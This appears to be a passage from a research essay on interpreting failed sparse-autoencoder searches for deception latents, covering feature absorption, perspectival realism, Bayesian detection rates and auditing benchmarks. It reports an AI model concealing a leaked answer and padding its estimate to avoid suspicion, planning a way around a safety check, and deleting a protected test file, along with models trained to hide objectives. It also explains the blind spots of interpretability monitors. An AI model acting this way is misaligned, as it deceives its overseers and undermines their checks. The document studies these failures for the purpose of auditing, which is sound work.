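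This fits Moustafa and colleagues' finding that a dictionary's latents, taken together, preserve most of the information about lying that probes can use. They add that in one setting, where models gave wrong answers in a harmful context, some probes did better on latents than on raw activations, perhaps because latents helped separate deception from signals about safety.

But the insider-trading result is weaker evidence about deception than it seems, because it compares trading with refusing, and a model can trade illegally without lying. Judging by their labels, the top latents may just reflect that some responses contain a trade. Each dictionary also had about 65,000 latents, so some of the largest differences over 149 prompts will have arisen by chance. Testing the chosen latents on new prompts, with honest and dishonest reports of the same trade, would address both problems.

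### Feature absorption

A latent with the right label can also stay silent because of how dictionaries are trained. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, two latents covered words that start with L, one for capitals and one for lowercase. This is ordinary feature splitting, and it does little harm if the auditor finds both latents.

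Absorption is harder to notice. A latent for "starts with L" might fire on "lamp", "lemon" and "letter" but not on "lion", because the dictionary has a separate latent for "lion" that also encodes its first letter. Someone who reads the passages where the general latent fires will see only words that start with L and have no reason to suspect an exception.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case with the letter S. One latent fired on most words that start with S but was silent on "short", for which the dictionary had another latent. The cause is the same saving on the sparsity penalty as for the coloured shapes. The word "short" always starts with S, so a "short" latent whose direction is the sum of the two features' directions can rebuild the activation alone, which costs less than firing both latents. The general latent then has to stay silent on "short". If s and h are the amounts of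 "starts with S" and "short" in the activation, it can do this by computing

f = ReLU(s − h)

which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the version with the exception. Unlike the general latents for colours and shapes, this one survives, because it is still needed for S-words that have no latent of their own.

The researchers confirmed this on artificial data with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, appear only alongside another, present on 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. It therefore missed a fifth of the inputs containing its feature, so its sensitivity was 80%, while its specificity remained 100%.

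Gemma still used the information that the general latent missed. Switching off the "short" latent changed how strongly the model favoured S as the first letter of "short" much more than switching off any other latent did. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of that latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent clearly fires in its place. Karvonen and colleagues observed that the general latent often still fires, but weakly. An auditor who counts only strong activations would record that latent as silent. When Anthropic screened training transcripts of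 Claude Mythos Preview (system card published April 2026), it flagged a transcript only if a latent's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A threshold like this keeps false alarms manageable, but a partly absorbed latent might not reach it.

The first-letter latents had high specificity and low sensitivity in the sparser dictionaries, and low specificity and high sensitivity in the less sparse ones. An auditor who compares dictionaries by reading the passages on which their latents fire will therefore tend to prefer the sparser one, even though its latents miss more of the cases they should detect.

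Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where absorption would matter, though they measured it on spelling. The conditions for absorption seem to hold for deception too. Perjury always involves deception, so if a dictionary has a perjury latent, training could reduce the sparsity penalty by keeping the general deception latent inactive in court scenes. Running more transcripts would not reveal the gap, because a latent that misses perjury for this reason will miss it every time. The auditor would have to know that the perjury latent exists and monitor it as well. Nobody has shown that absorption caused the silences in *The Secret Agenda*.

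### An accidental query in the Mythos Preview audit

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew a conclusion from silent latents in an early version of the model. Anthropic had told this version not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked value without mentioning this. It also widened the margin of error around its answer, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

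Anthropic examined the transcript with a dictionary trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. No concerning latents were active when the model wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the query was an accident. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired as the model adjusted the margin of error.

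The later activity makes the earlier silence more informative, because it acts as a partial positive control, a check that the latents can fire when their target is present. It rules out some explanations of the silence but not others:

| Possible reason for the silence | Does the later firing count against it? |
|---|---|
| The dictionary has no latents for cheating | Yes |
| Its latents do not work on this version of the model | Yes |
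| The latents fire only once the cheating is visible in the text | No |
| The latents respond to concealing a breach but not to planning one | No |
| The model did not intend to see the answer | No |

The third row matters because the text had changed. By the time the latents fired, the transcript contained the leaked answer and the model was writing about how to avoid looking suspicious. When the model wrote the query, nothing in the transcript suggested cheating, and this would have been true even if it had made the query too broad on purpose.

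Other transcripts in the same audit make this explanation less likely. In one, a safety check stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script, and the model planned a way around it. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned neither. In another, a latent for security risks fired as soon as the model began inspecting a protected process for login credentials. So the latents can fire without an open admission. But both actions look suspicious, whereas an overly broad database query is an ordinary mistake.

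It is also unclear whether such latents track an intention to break a rule or recognition that something is wrong. When Anthropic strongly amplified a latent for unsafe and risky code, the model searched for credentials less often and refused more often. Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. If the judgement is important for making them fire, they might stay silent when a model plans something forbidden without treating it as wrong.

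A better control would compare transcripts in which a model deliberately writes an overly broad query to get at forbidden records, without saying so, with transcripts in which it writes such a query by mistake. If the latents fired on most of the deliberate queries and few of the accidental ones, their not firing in the original case would be good evidence of an accident. Without that comparison, an accident is still the more natural reading, but mainly because the model was working on an unrelated problem.

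Anthropic interpreted the lack of feature activation differently in another transcript from the audit, in which the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. An activation verbalizer, a tool much like a natural language autoencoder, produced descriptions showing grader awareness on about 10% of the tokens. As in the audit of Mythos 5, the dictionary did not pick this up, and Anthropic suspected that the dictionary might be too small. For the query, all the descriptions Anthropic quotes come from after the answer appeared, so they do not provide a similar check on the moment when the model wrote the query.

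## What absence means if features are relative to a perspective

When Anthropic suspected that its dictionary was too small to pick up grader awareness, it assumed the model contained something a larger dictionary could find. This was reasonable because another tool had already found signs of grader awareness. On the perspectival reading, though, whether a model has a feature depends on the perspective, and there is no further question of whether the feature is "really" there. This idea comes from the philosophy of science, and objections raised there help separate the parts of an absence claim that depend on a dictionary from the parts that do not.

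### Perspectival realism

Realists about science hold that successful theories describe a world that is the same for every observer. Relativists hold that theories are true only for people who share certain assumptions or methods. In *Perspectivism*, Massimi treats perspectival realism as an attempt at a middle ground between the two. On her account, it is a view about how people gain knowledge, not a claim that the facts change with the observer.

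Ronald Giere brought the view into current debate with a 2006 book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* sets out his main argument, which begins with eyesight. What we see depends on both the object and our eyes, which respond to only some wavelengths of light. Giere argued that scientific instruments are selective in the same way. A CAT scan uses X-rays and shows the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays and shows which parts are active. Researchers choose between them based on what they want to know. Theoretical models also pick out some aspects of their target and leave out others, so Giere thought scientists should not call a model true without qualification, but should say only that it resembles its target closely enough in the respects that matter for their purposes.

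Giere did not mean that scientists make up what they find. Massimi (2012), in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, recounts Giere's example of Brunelleschi, who painted the Baptistery in Florence from one spot and then used a mirror to check that the painting matched the building as it looked from there. The building is there whichever spot we choose, but we can only see it from some particular spot.

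Another of Giere's examples is closer to an absence claim. In *Scientific Perspectivism*, a review of the book, Brandon mentions a carpet seen by a trichromat, who has the usual three kinds of colour receptor, and a dichromat, who has two. If the carpet has a red pattern on a green background, the dichromat may see no pattern. Giere held that perspectives are always compatible, and here they are, if each person says how the carpet looks to someone with their kind of eyes. The two people contradict each other only if the dichromat says the carpet itself has no pattern.

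### Which facts are relative?

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, accepts that we always investigate things from some vantage point but denies that this makes our knowledge relative. The Mercator map shows the shapes of the continents fairly well and their sizes badly, while the Peters map does the reverse. We can call one map better than the other in some respect because the continents have shapes and sizes of their own. In his view, perspectivism is controversial only when it also claims that we cannot know facts independent of any perspective, or that there are no such facts.

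Chakravartty argues that supposedly perspectival facts usually turn out to be ordinary facts about dispositions. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. Its solubility doesn't depend on perspective, because salt has a single disposition that shows itself in some conditions and not in others. He treats measurement the same way. How an object makes a particular instrument respond is a fact for everyone, including people who use a different instrument.

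Massimi replies by asking how we know about such dispositions. A realist might say that our instruments work, and that the best explanation of their success is that the dispositions are real. Massimi thinks this risks circularity, because the instrument is the evidence for the property and the property is the evidence that the instrument is reliable. One of her examples is J. J. Thomson's 1897 work on cathode rays, in which he inferred the mass-to-charge ratio of tiny particles from how far a magnetic field bent the rays. Her solution is that the truth of a belief depends only on nature, while our justification for holding it depends on our perspective.

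This view is weaker than that of Giere, who wrote that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". The perspectival reading of features is closer to Giere's view.

These arguments are about nebulae, electrons and fluids, so applying them to dictionaries is an extrapolation. The cases also differ because astronomers know a nebula only through their instruments, whereas researchers with full access to a language model have every weight and activation as an exact number. The vantage point affects only how they divide those numbers into parts.

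*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues against looking for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the true one. The argument rests on an analogy with other sciences, and a neural network might turn out to be simpler than an animal. But the analogy is useful for thinking about absence. A complete list of the cell types in a human body does not include a heart, but nobody would infer from it that the body has no heart.

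### Three forms of absence

To apply this to dictionaries, we can write absence as a relation between a concept c and a vantage point v:

A(c, v) = no latent at vantage point v meets the criterion for c

The criterion has to be definite. It might require a latent to fire on at least 80% of the deceptive passages in a fixed test set and on at most 1% of the honest ones. An auditor could then make three different claims:

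- local absence: A(c, v₀), where v₀ is the vantage point the auditor used
- absence throughout a range: A(c, v) for every v in a stated range R
- absence without qualification: the model has no feature for c

Suppose the concept is falsifying test results, and it appears on 2 of every 10 million tokens. Auditors search for it in three dictionaries like the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet. They find no latent for it at widths of 1 million and 4 million, but they find one at 34 million. These results are invented, but the frequency rule predicts them.

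| Claim | True or false? |
|---|---|
| No latent at 1 million | True |
| No latent at 4 million | True |
| No latent at 34 million | False |
| No latent at either 1 million or 4 million | True |
| No latent at any of the three widths | False |
| The model has no such feature | Disputed |

If the auditors made no mistakes, no later discovery can overturn their verdicts on the claims that mention a width. But training one more dictionary can reverse a verdict on the unqualified claim, even though the model has not changed.

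On Giere's version of perspectivism, the unqualified claim that a model lacks a deception feature is incomplete, like the statement that Vienna is to the east. It becomes true or false once someone adds the vantage point. On Massimi's version, the claim was true or false all along, and the narrower dictionaries gave the auditor at most some justification for believing it. Chakravartty's argument fits the local claim well. It is a fact for everyone that this model yields no such latent when researchers train a 4-million-latent dictionary on it, just as it is a fact for everyone that salt does not dissolve in saturated water. An auditor can therefore report local absence without being any kind of relativist.

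The local claim may be about the auditor's particular dictionary or about all dictionaries that the same settings could produce. Leask and colleagues found that a few latents differ even between dictionaries of equal width, so a single training run cannot show that every dictionary produced with those settings would lack the feature.

Saying that a model has a feature relative to a range is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that a latent for the feature exists somewhere in the range, or everywhere in it. If the latent had to exist everywhere, an auditor could report that the model lacks the feature because of one badly trained dictionary. For safety purposes, "absent" should mean absent throughout the range, and a result like the one in the table should count as mixed.

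### Why presence is easier to establish

An auditor needs only one dictionary to show that a concept has a latent somewhere in a range, but has to check every dictionary in the range to show that it has none. For example, five widths, four levels of sparsity, three kinds of training text and ten layers make 600 combinations. If the first dictionary has no good latent for the concept, the auditor has to check the other 599 before concluding that the whole range lacks one.

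Chakravartty's argument about partial knowledge doesn't distinguish between claims of presence and claims of absence. Giere thought that an incomplete model is perspectival because it leaves things out. Chakravartty answers that part of the truth is still the truth, and that a correct description of the front of a house is compatible with descriptions of its other sides. This is right about what the description includes, but someone who has seen only the front of the house can't conclude that it has no back door.

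An auditor needs all 600 dictionaries because wider dictionaries can lose general latents, so a negative result at the greatest width does not carry over to the narrower ones. Width differs in this respect from the resolution of a microscope. Chakravartty notes that a scanning tunnelling microscope blurs details smaller than about 0.1 nanometres across. A sharper instrument would show those details as well as the larger structures, so a search with the sharpest one would cover the rest.

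Another shortcut uses the fact that the readout claim entails the dictionary claim. Suppose the criterion is to separate a fixed set of deceptive passages from a set of honest ones without error, using one activation per passage from a given layer. If no linear rule can do this, then no latent in a dictionary like those for Claude 3 Sonnet can, whatever the dictionary's width, sparsity or training text. A computer can check whether such a rule exists, so a single calculation could establish absence for every dictionary of this type at that layer. But the calculation needs many examples. If each activation has 4,000 numbers, some linear rule will separate almost any 4,001 passages, even with random labels, so a test set that small could almost never show absence. The calculation is also unlikely to show absence for the concepts that worry auditors, because a capable model's activations will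 often contain the information in linear form, as they did for harmful intent.

Establishing presence also takes some care, because a large range offers many chances for a false match. Suppose a test set has ten deceptive passages and ten honest ones, and every latent fires on each passage with probability one half, regardless of content. The chance that a given latent fires on all the deceptive passages and none of the honest ones is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million, so about 11 of 12 million live latents would pass by luck. This is the worst case, since latents that fire less often would pass less often. Testing the 11 on another twenty passages would probably eliminate them all. Because the auditor has to check only a few candidates, establishing presence still takes far less work than establishing absence.

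### A range that is too narrow or too broad

The value of a claim that a feature is absent throughout a range of dictionary sizes depends on the range. An auditor who may choose a narrow range can easily get the desired result. In the example of falsified test results, a developer who wanted a clean report could set the upper limit at 4 million and truthfully state that no dictionary in the range has a latent for them. An auditor could also choose a narrow range in good faith, because wide dictionaries are expensive and the auditor may use whichever ones are available.

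A range with no upper limit has the opposite fault. It includes dictionaries with one latent for every input, and the training loss does nothing to rule these out. To see why, scale all the activations to length 1 and leave out the constant b. Suppose that there are n different activations, x₁ to xₙ, and let m be the largest value of xⱼ · xₖ for any two of them. Give latent k the direction xₖ and the strength

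fₖ(x) = ReLU(xₖ · x − m) / (1 − m)

For the activation xₖ, the strength is (1 − m) / (1 − m) = 1. For every other activation in the list, xₖ · x is at most m, so the strength is 0. The dictionary rebuilds each activation perfectly with a single latent, and its sparsity penalty is λ. No other dictionary that rebuilds them perfectly has a lower penalty, because arrows that add up to an arrow of length 1 must have a total length of at least 1.

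This dictionary is a lookup table. It has a perfect latent for each individual lie in the list, but none for lying in general. To count concepts that have split, an auditor has to allow groups of latents as well as single ones. But in a lookup table every set of inputs has a matching group, whether the set is all the lies, the lies told by people called Alice, or a random selection of passages, so no concept could be absent. If the auditor insists on a single latent, the one for lying in general is missing here but may well exist in a narrower dictionary, which is also in the range.

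The limit on training text matters as well as the limit on width. If the range includes dictionaries trained on any text, researchers could choose text that makes one distinction stand out, and even a small dictionary trained on it would probably learn a latent for that distinction. As the range grows to include more such dictionaries, absence from all of them comes close to the readout claim, that no linear probe can find the concept. An auditor could establish that claim by studying probes, without using dictionaries.

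### Can the purpose of the audit fix the range?

Leask and colleagues choose the dictionary size to suit the task, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* likewise argues that researchers should judge a decomposition by its usefulness for a goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. Some perspectivists think truth also depends on purposes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Teller holds that scientific claims are approximately true relative to the aims of scientists in a particular context. If purposes can help determine which claims are true, perhaps they can also determine a range of dictionary sizes.

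In some cases, the purpose of a claim determines the range of vantage points exactly. Suppose a company plans to monitor its model with the 4-million dictionary and needs to know whether that dictionary has a latent for falsified test results. It does not. The 34-million dictionary does have one, but that is irrelevant unless the company is willing to run that dictionary instead. The range therefore contains only the 4-million dictionary, and local absence is the right claim to report.

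A regulator deciding whether the company may release the model needs a broader range of dictionary sizes, but the purpose still limits it. By the frequency rule, a concept that appears on 2 of every 10 million tokens needs roughly 5 million live latents to have an even chance of getting its own. The 4-million dictionary has only 2.7 million live latents, so a range that stops there is too narrow for this concept. The range should also include narrower dictionaries, because a more general latent might have covered the concept before splitting into specific ones. The regulator cares about how the model will behave on new inputs, so the latents have to work on new passages. The latents in a lookup table would hardly ever fire on a passage outside the list. Requiring success on new passages, and limiting how many latents may form a group, rules out the absurdly wide dictionaries without setting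 an arbitrary maximum width.

So the company and the regulator can draw valid but different conclusions from the same three results. The company reports that its monitor has no latent for falsified test results, while the regulator finds one within the range of dictionary sizes that matters for release. Neither may choose the range after seeing the results.

Purposes leave some room for choice. The regulator has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before it is no longer worth looking for, and the company may prefer a different answer. They can argue about how much risk is acceptable, but they cannot settle that by examining dictionaries. The exact limits of the range matter only if moving them slightly would reverse the verdict. In that case, the result depends on a choice that the purpose may not be precise enough to determine.

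An auditor who uses the frequency rule to show that a range is broad enough for deception also risks the circularity that Massimi describes, because the rule comes from concepts that researchers looked for in the same kind of dictionary whose coverage is in question. Those concepts also all had one-word names. Targets that researchers have established in some other way, such as the refusal direction, are a more independent check.

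If features depend on perspective, enumerative safety faces a bigger problem. It was attractive because it might rule out dangers that nobody had thought of. But a claim about "all features" is as incomplete as "no deception feature" until it specifies the perspective, and it is much harder to see how to do that for unknown dangers. An auditor has no estimate of their frequency, no test passages and no criterion for identifying them, so the purpose of the audit doesn't help the auditor decide how wide a range of dictionaries to check.

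### Danger does not depend on a dictionary

Suppose that, to end a conversation, a model tells a customer it has issued a refund when it knows it has not. The model has deceived the customer whichever dictionary an auditor uses, and even if nobody has trained one. A critic could therefore object that the perspectival reading doesn't address what people want to know, which is whether the model will deceive them, because the answer to that question doesn't depend on the width of a dictionary.

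Chakravartty's account of dispositions supports the critic. A model might deceive people only when a task is impossible and nobody seems to be checking, just as salt dissolves only in suitable conditions. If so, it is still true from every perspective that the model would deceive people in those conditions.

A perspectivist can accept all this and reply that the critic is not talking about features. "The model will deceive customers" is a claim about the model's dispositions. The claim that the model represents the truth about the refund, whatever any dictionary contains, is about the information in its activations. Neither claim mentions latents, so neither is relative to a dictionary's width. On this reply, if "the model has no deception feature" still means something definite without reference to a perspective, it is a claim about behaviour or information.

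*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* notes that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside a model, which philosophers call the vehicle, and for the property that the component represents, which they call the content. This distinction supports the reply because it lets a perspectivist say that only the list of vehicles is relative. In the earlier example of three acts in three settings, that list depended on the dictionary's width, but the model's ability to represent deception did not.

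But the reply goes too far if it implies that every claim about vehicles depends on a dictionary. A model refuses less often when its refusal direction is removed. This is a fact about a particular direction, and it would be true even if sparse autoencoders did not exist. A critic could build on such cases to define features without dictionaries. On this definition, a model has a feature for c at a given layer if some direction there tracks c and removing that direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

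This definition still requires choices about the layer, the test passages and how large an effect must be. It could also miss a concept represented by several directions. But it does not involve dictionary width, and the claim that no such direction exists is at least partly a claim about features. The critic is therefore right that some facts about a model's internal components do not depend on any dictionary.

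A more selective perspectivism remains, in which there may be no perspective-free answer to which latents are the model's basic parts, but there are perspective-free facts about its weights and activations, the effects of changing either, and its behaviour. Chakravartty argues that perspectivism is hard to make sense of once it implies that different perspectives create different worlds. The selective version avoids this problem because all the dictionaries for a layer divide up the same activations.

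The objection does not help an auditor whose only evidence is a failed search for a latent. It shows that whether the model will deceive people does not depend on perspective, but the auditor still has to find out whether it will, and the search covered only some ways of dividing up the activations.

### True features, useful tools and perspectives

Two other views of features lead to different readings of the same results. A believer in true features holds that the model has a finite set of basic units, which a good enough method would recover. Leask and colleagues mention an earlier conjecture of this kind, that a sufficiently wide dictionary might identify the "true features". An instrumentalist regards latents as tools for predicting or controlling what the model does, and takes no position on whether they correspond to anything the model represents.

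| Result | Believer in true features | Perspectivist | Instrumentalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latent at 1 or 4 million, a latent at 34 million | Corrects any earlier report that the model had no such feature | Keeps the earlier results and states their widths | Adopts the widest dictionary if it predicts better |
| One general latent at 4 million, several specific ones at 34 million | Tries to find out which are the basic units | Works out how the two sets correspond | Uses whichever set predicts better |
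| No latent anywhere in the range, but a linear probe works | Keeps looking for the feature or its parts | Reports both results | Uses the probe and stops looking |

The believer thinks that the narrower dictionaries missed something that was there all along. This explanation fits falsified test results, because the concept was rare and the dictionaries had no room for it. It fits less well when a general latent splits, because the believer would then have to say whether deception or perjury is the basic unit, and different dictionaries support different answers. If the specific latents turn out to be combinations of simpler ones, as many did in the meta-dictionary experiment, the believer would look for the simpler parts.

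A perspectivist would accept both sets of latents but should also explain how they relate, which should be possible if the perspectives are compatible. GPT-2's general weekday latent is an example of such a relation, since it was close to the average of the latents for single days. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sandra Mitchell similarly aims to integrate partial models into a fuller account of their target. The encyclopedia also reports Margaret Morrison's objection that some models of the atomic nucleus seem too deeply inconsistent for the differences to be explained by each model selecting different aspects. If two dictionaries for the same layer conflicted like this, a perspectivist would have reason to suspect that at least one of them was faulty.

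The instrumentalist has the least work to do but can miss a warning. Suppose the 34-million dictionary's latent for falsified test results predicts nothing better than an existing probe does. An instrumentalist would have no use for the latent, but a believer would ask what it represents and whether the model uses it, and might discover a kind of falsification missing from the probe's training examples.

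Existing evidence does not settle which of these views is correct. Leask and colleagues doubled the width of a GPT-2 dictionary four times, from 768 to 12,288 latents, and each wider dictionary added latents with new information. If a finite set of true features exists, the new information should eventually run out. It had not done so by 12,288 latents, but even a small model may have many more features than that. The composite latents they found in wide dictionaries are harder to reconcile with a finite set of true features, although these may be a fault of the training method, which rewards combinations. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

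The disagreement matters most in practice when an auditor has to decide whether to pay for another dictionary. The believer has a reason to continue as long as each wider dictionary reveals something new. A perspectivist can stop once the search has covered the range the audit's purpose requires, and an instrumentalist can stop as soon as another tool does the job better.

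## How much a failed search lowers the probability

An auditor who has searched several dictionaries and found no deception latent should lower the probability of deception by an amount that depends mainly on the detection rate, the probability that a search finds its target if the target is there. A failed search is strong evidence that the target is absent if the detection rate is 95%, but almost no evidence if the rate is 5%.

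### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Statisticians like to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that this can't be literally true, and Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts the argument. Write h for the hypothesis that something exists and e for finding it. Then

P(e | h) > P(e | not h) exactly when P(not e | h) < P(not e | not h)

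because finding and not finding have probabilities that add up to 1. So if finding a deception latent would be evidence that a model deceives, failing to find one has to be evidence that it does not, however slight. Sober concluded that the slogan must really mean that such evidence is usually weak.

Strevens suggests a different reading, using the example of an expedition that looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one would show that the form existed. How much a failed search counts against the form depends on how likely the failure was even if the form existed, and so on where the animals lived, how often they fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right places. Experts may disagree about all of this. They would then agree that the failure counts against the form but not about how much, so they couldn't settle whether the form probably never existed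 or the expedition should have kept digging. On this reading, the slogan means that a failed search is not *objective* evidence of absence unless it has covered every possible place. Strevens offers this as an interpretation and thinks the doctrine may go too far.

He also excludes expeditions whose truck breaks down on the way, since they provide no evidence about fossils. Searching a dictionary too small to include the concept is similarly uninformative, but the auditor may not realize that the dictionary is too small.

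Finding a latent labelled "deception" proves less than finding a fossil. A fossil proves that the animal existed, but the latent may have the wrong label, or may fire only when the model describes deception. However, an auditor's detection rate is much easier to study than an expedition's. Researchers can try to measure it by training a behaviour into a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it, whereas nobody can bury a known number of fossils and wait millions of years to see how many an expedition finds.

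### Bayes' rule for a search that finds nothing

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the target. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the search reports the target when it is absent. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(target | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 30%, f is 5% and d is 60%. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the target, and the search misses it in 120 of them. The other 700 do not have the target, and the search finds nothing in 665 of them. So 120 of the 785 models with a clean result have the target, or about 15%. With a detection rate of 95%, the search would miss the target in only 15 models, and the probability would fall to 15 in 680, or about 2%.

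The 60% figure comes from the share of London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found a latent in their widest dictionary. Boroughs are not much like deception, so the estimate is only a placeholder.

The starting figure of 30% is also just an example, but the effect of the search is easy to carry over to other starting points. A clean result multiplies the odds by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

which is 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42, in the example. An auditor who began at 1% would end at about 0.4%.

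The false-alarm rate matters little if it is well below the detection rate. Raising it from 5% to 20% only raises the probability of deception after a failed search from 15% to 18%. But it matters a great deal if the auditor looks for a latent that represents deception in general, because honest models represent that too. If a search finds such a latent in 95% of deceptive models and 95% of honest ones, a failed search multiplies the odds of deception by 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, which leaves the probability at 30%.

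### The target has to exist apart from the dictionary

The perspectival reading makes the detection rate hard to define. If a model has a deception feature only relative to a dictionary, an auditor who searches a dictionary without such a latent has not missed anything. The detection rate would then measure only how well the auditor finds latents that are in the dictionary, and it could be 100% for a dictionary that is far too small. An auditor can report that one dictionary lacks a latent without knowing any detection rate, but needs the rate to conclude something about the model. That rate is defined only if the target's presence in the model does not depend on which dictionary anyone trains.

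Information that a probe can read from the activations is a target of this kind, and so is a behaviour. The boroughs qualify because Claude could list them when asked.

The two kinds of target can have very different detection rates, because a search for a behaviour can fail at more points. The model may produce the behaviour without representing it, the dictionary may have no latent for the representation, or the auditor may overlook the latent:

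d = P(represented | behaviour) × P(latent | represented) × P(auditor finds it | latent)

If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the detection rate is about 43%, and a clean result lowers the probability from 30% to 20%. The 0.9 and 0.8 are invented, but an auditor who uses the 60% figure for a behaviour implicitly sets both to 1.

### Adding a second dictionary

Suppose an auditor repeats the search with another dictionary that also has a detection rate of 60%. If its misses and false alarms are independent of the first dictionary's, it will find 72 of the 120 targets still hidden, and the probability will fall from 15% to about 7%. If it has the same misses and false alarms as the first, the probability will stay at 15%.

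A figure of 60% for one dictionary could mean that every target has an independent 60% chance of appearing in each dictionary, or that 60% of targets always appear and 40% never do. After failed searches of ten dictionaries, an auditor who assumed independence would put the probability at about 1 in 13,000, when it might still be 15%.

The truth could easily be in between. Suppose that 20% of targets are out of reach of every dictionary, and that each dictionary independently finds 75% of the rest. One dictionary still has a detection rate of 60%. But the auditor can't find the other 20% by adding dictionaries, so the probability will never fall below about 8% (ignoring false alarms).

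### How far dictionaries share their blind spots

The simplest way to get another dictionary is to change the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the latents of dictionaries that differed only in seed. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, only 30% of latents were shared. For the smaller Pythia-160M, two dictionaries with 32,768 latents shared 42%. Among nine such dictionaries, about 35% of each one's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings, so one training run probably misses many features that another would find.

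This overlap is much lower than the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and is higher with the older kind of sparsity penalty than with the newer designs that keep a fixed number of latents active.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent in one dictionary had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it, because most reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction.

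On this evidence, much of what a new seed adds is trivial. But rare latents were the least reproducible in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, and a latent for an unusual kind of deception would be rare. Gerasimov and colleagues show how to build a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several runs and keeping those most likely to reappear, but an auditor trying to rule out a feature should probably keep the rest too.

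They also found that the unstable latents occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run, as though each dictionary had divided that region differently. A latent that fails to reappear may therefore have been split among other latents. A search of the labels would then miss it, but a probe on all the latents together might still detect it.

Neither study directly measures the most important blind spot, which is concepts that every dictionary misses. Both start from latents found in at least one dictionary, so these concepts do not affect their figures.

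Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what dictionaries fail to rebuild. They compared the size of the error on each token across public dictionaries of several widths for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The wide dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as the narrow ones. The researchers also separated the part of the error that a linear function of the activation could predict from the part it could not. In the middle layers they examined, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, at a given level of sparsity. If this trend continues, extra width will not remove that part of the error.

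That is a reason to expect shared blind spots, but it doesn't prove they exist. A token can be hard to reconstruct because it involves many ordinary concepts at once, and a dictionary can reconstruct a token well while missing a small but important concept.

Two dictionaries that differ only in their seed can miss the same concept for the same reason. If both were trained on web text, they will both have trouble with things that happen mainly in chats, as in the refusal experiment. The concept may also be too rare for dictionaries of that width, or the same language model may write misleading labels for both. An auditor can get a more independent search than a new seed provides by changing the training text, combining a narrow dictionary with a wide one, or also using a probe or a natural language autoencoder.

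### Testing the search on planted behaviours

For an audit, a positive control is usually a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden objective or a bad habit (a "model organism"). The auditors don't know what the researchers planted, and the share of planted behaviours they find is an estimate of the detection rate.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams of researchers investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes repeating the game with AI agents. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions.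 It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts it flagged.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and passing off hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on made-up documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. They report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts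 before being trained not to confess, and on about 2% after the stronger method.

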